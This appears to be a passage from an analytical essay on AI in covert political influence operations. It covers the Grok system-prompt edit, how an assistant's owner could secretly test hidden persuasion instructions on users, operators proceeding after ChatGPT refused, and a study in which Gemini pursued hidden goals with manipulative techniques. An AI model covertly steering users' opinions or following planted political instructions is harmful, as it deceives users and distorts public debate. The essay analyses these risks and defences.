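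Slow adoption is another possible explanation. Linch suggests that experiments and real users may both be getting less persuasion out of the newest models than the models can produce. The exposed operators mostly used ChatGPT for translation, short comments and office work. One Telegram channel in the think-tank operation, posing as an American outlet, promised readers "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy", so its operators were not consistently using AI to check their English. Operators may start to use AI more capably. Drozdiak (2026), in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, reports that foreign governments have used AI to plan large propaganda campaigns, though it wasn't clear in October that they were using these methods against the midterms.

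Better planning could help an operation find an audience, which would make optimized text more valuable. Until then, an operator who improves only the wording is likely to gain very little, because adoption is slow and few people are paying attention.

### An actor who controls the assistant

Whoever controls a popular assistant already has an audience. On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt, the hidden instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. The company said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to set up a team to monitor the chatbot around the clock.

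One edit changed the answers given to a very large number of people, but it was so clumsy that users noticed almost immediately, and nobody measured whether it changed any opinions. A subtler instruction could go unnoticed for longer but might have little effect. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* found that hidden persuasion moved opinion on basic income by only about 1 percentage point.

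Small effects matter more when an assistant has many users. If 20 million voters used one and it moved 1% of them, that would be 200,000 people. Making it 6% to 32% more persuasive, the range from the British reward-model tests, would move another 12,000 to 64,000 people. These figures are speculative because the true effect could easily be zero instead of 1%, and it would probably be smaller for a choice between two well-known candidates.

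The owner of an assistant could also optimize its messages more easily than any other covert actor could. It could give randomly chosen users different hidden instructions and later compare how those users answer political questions, using millions of users instead of thousands of paid respondents. The main obstacles are that employees could reveal the scheme and that outsiders can test the assistant. Publishing system prompts helps against edits like the one to Grok, but it would not reveal a bias introduced during training.

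### What safeguards can stop

ChatGPT refused to help plan the operation against Takaichi, but it went ahead anyway. About two weeks later, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The results were poor. None of the YouTube videos OpenAI found had more than four views, and the most popular image on the art site Pixiv had 108.

Refusals work best when the purpose of a request is clear. In the operation on American data centers, ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory personal attacks on a Chinese dissident but did write comments blaming data centers for higher electricity bills. Many Americans sincerely hold that opinion, so the text alone doesn't show who is behind it.

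Accuracy rules have the same limit, because an operation that picks a real grievance and hides only its identity can persuade with true statements. Telling GPT-4o to be truthful made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, but the data-center posts linked to genuine news stories.

Detection depends more on behavior than on writing style. Some operators removed long dashes from ChatGPT's text because readers associate them with AI, but left other clues. Facebook's public information on page managers showed that several supposed Argentine news outlets were run from Pakistan, Uruguay and Armenia. The supposed Israeli think tank called Germany's former "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for it. Optimization may make an operation easier to catch, because using one winning text on many accounts links them.

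Companies and governments can also share information. OpenAI began investigating the African articles after a tip from Meta. But *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that cooperation among the American federal government, the states and industry weakened before the midterms.

Disclosure can reduce persuasion, as it did in the experiment with a GPT-5.6 model, but a covert operator will not label its own posts. Rules that require platforms to publish information, such as the location of a page's managers, are more useful here because they don't rely on the operator's honesty.

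### Testing models for manipulation

Developers can also test how well a model manipulates people before they release it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this kind on Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, in nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. The paper defines manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting facts, so persuasion with sound evidence doesn't count.

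Participants rated their opinion on a question about public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100. Some then talked with the model for at least five turns, while a control group read one-sided information cards. The model always had a hidden goal. In one condition, it was instructed to use specific manipulative techniques. In the other, it could choose its methods but was instructed not to invent information or deceive. Afterwards, participants rated their opinion again and could act on it, including with money.

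The model used manipulative techniques when told to, and it changed people's beliefs and behavior. The results varied by topic and country, so a reassuring result on health questions in the United States is weak evidence about political questions in India. How often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how successful it was.

Given this last finding, a developer could train a model to avoid manipulative language without making it less persuasive. A model optimized to persuade with true facts might also look harmless in a test that only counts manipulative techniques, so tests also need to measure opinion change. Akbulut and colleagues measure this, but only among paid participants.

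Developers disagree about how much weight to give this risk. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework listed persuasion among the dangerous capabilities the company tracked. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025 and said it would instead rely on usage rules, such as a ban on political campaigning, and on investigations of misuse. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, with a threshold for models that could substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings and cause severe harm. The reward model's 6% gain on commercial systems is unlikely to cross that threshold by itself.

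The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. That rule is hard to apply to a covert operation that shifts many people's opinions slightly, because the harm to each person is small. Akbulut and colleagues point out that such harms could still add up for society.

### Open models and where to put the controls

These developer safeguards don't bind someone who trains an open-source model on their own computers. Optimization helps such a model most, as it did the small Llama model in Britain, and the model's owner can remove refusals and accuracy rules. The Chinese teams reportedly already used local models, including DeepSeek and Qwen. But the operators behind the data-center posts chose ChatGPT even though capable Chinese models were available, so safeguards on commercial systems still catch some people.

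They also reveal operations that would otherwise stay hidden. OpenAI learned about the Chinese program because one participant used ChatGPT to edit reports. If operators use only local models, developers will lose this source of information, and platforms will have to find the accounts by other means.

Policy therefore can't depend mainly on controlling who has a persuasive model. It can do more to limit distribution, by removing fake accounts faster, requiring disclosure of who runs pages, and getting chatbots to warn users when a claim has few reliable sources. Opinion data is also scarce. An open model is free to download, but tens of thousands of conversations with measured opinion change are expensive to collect, especially in secret. Researchers who publish such data, or a reward model trained on it, would save a covert operator most of that work.
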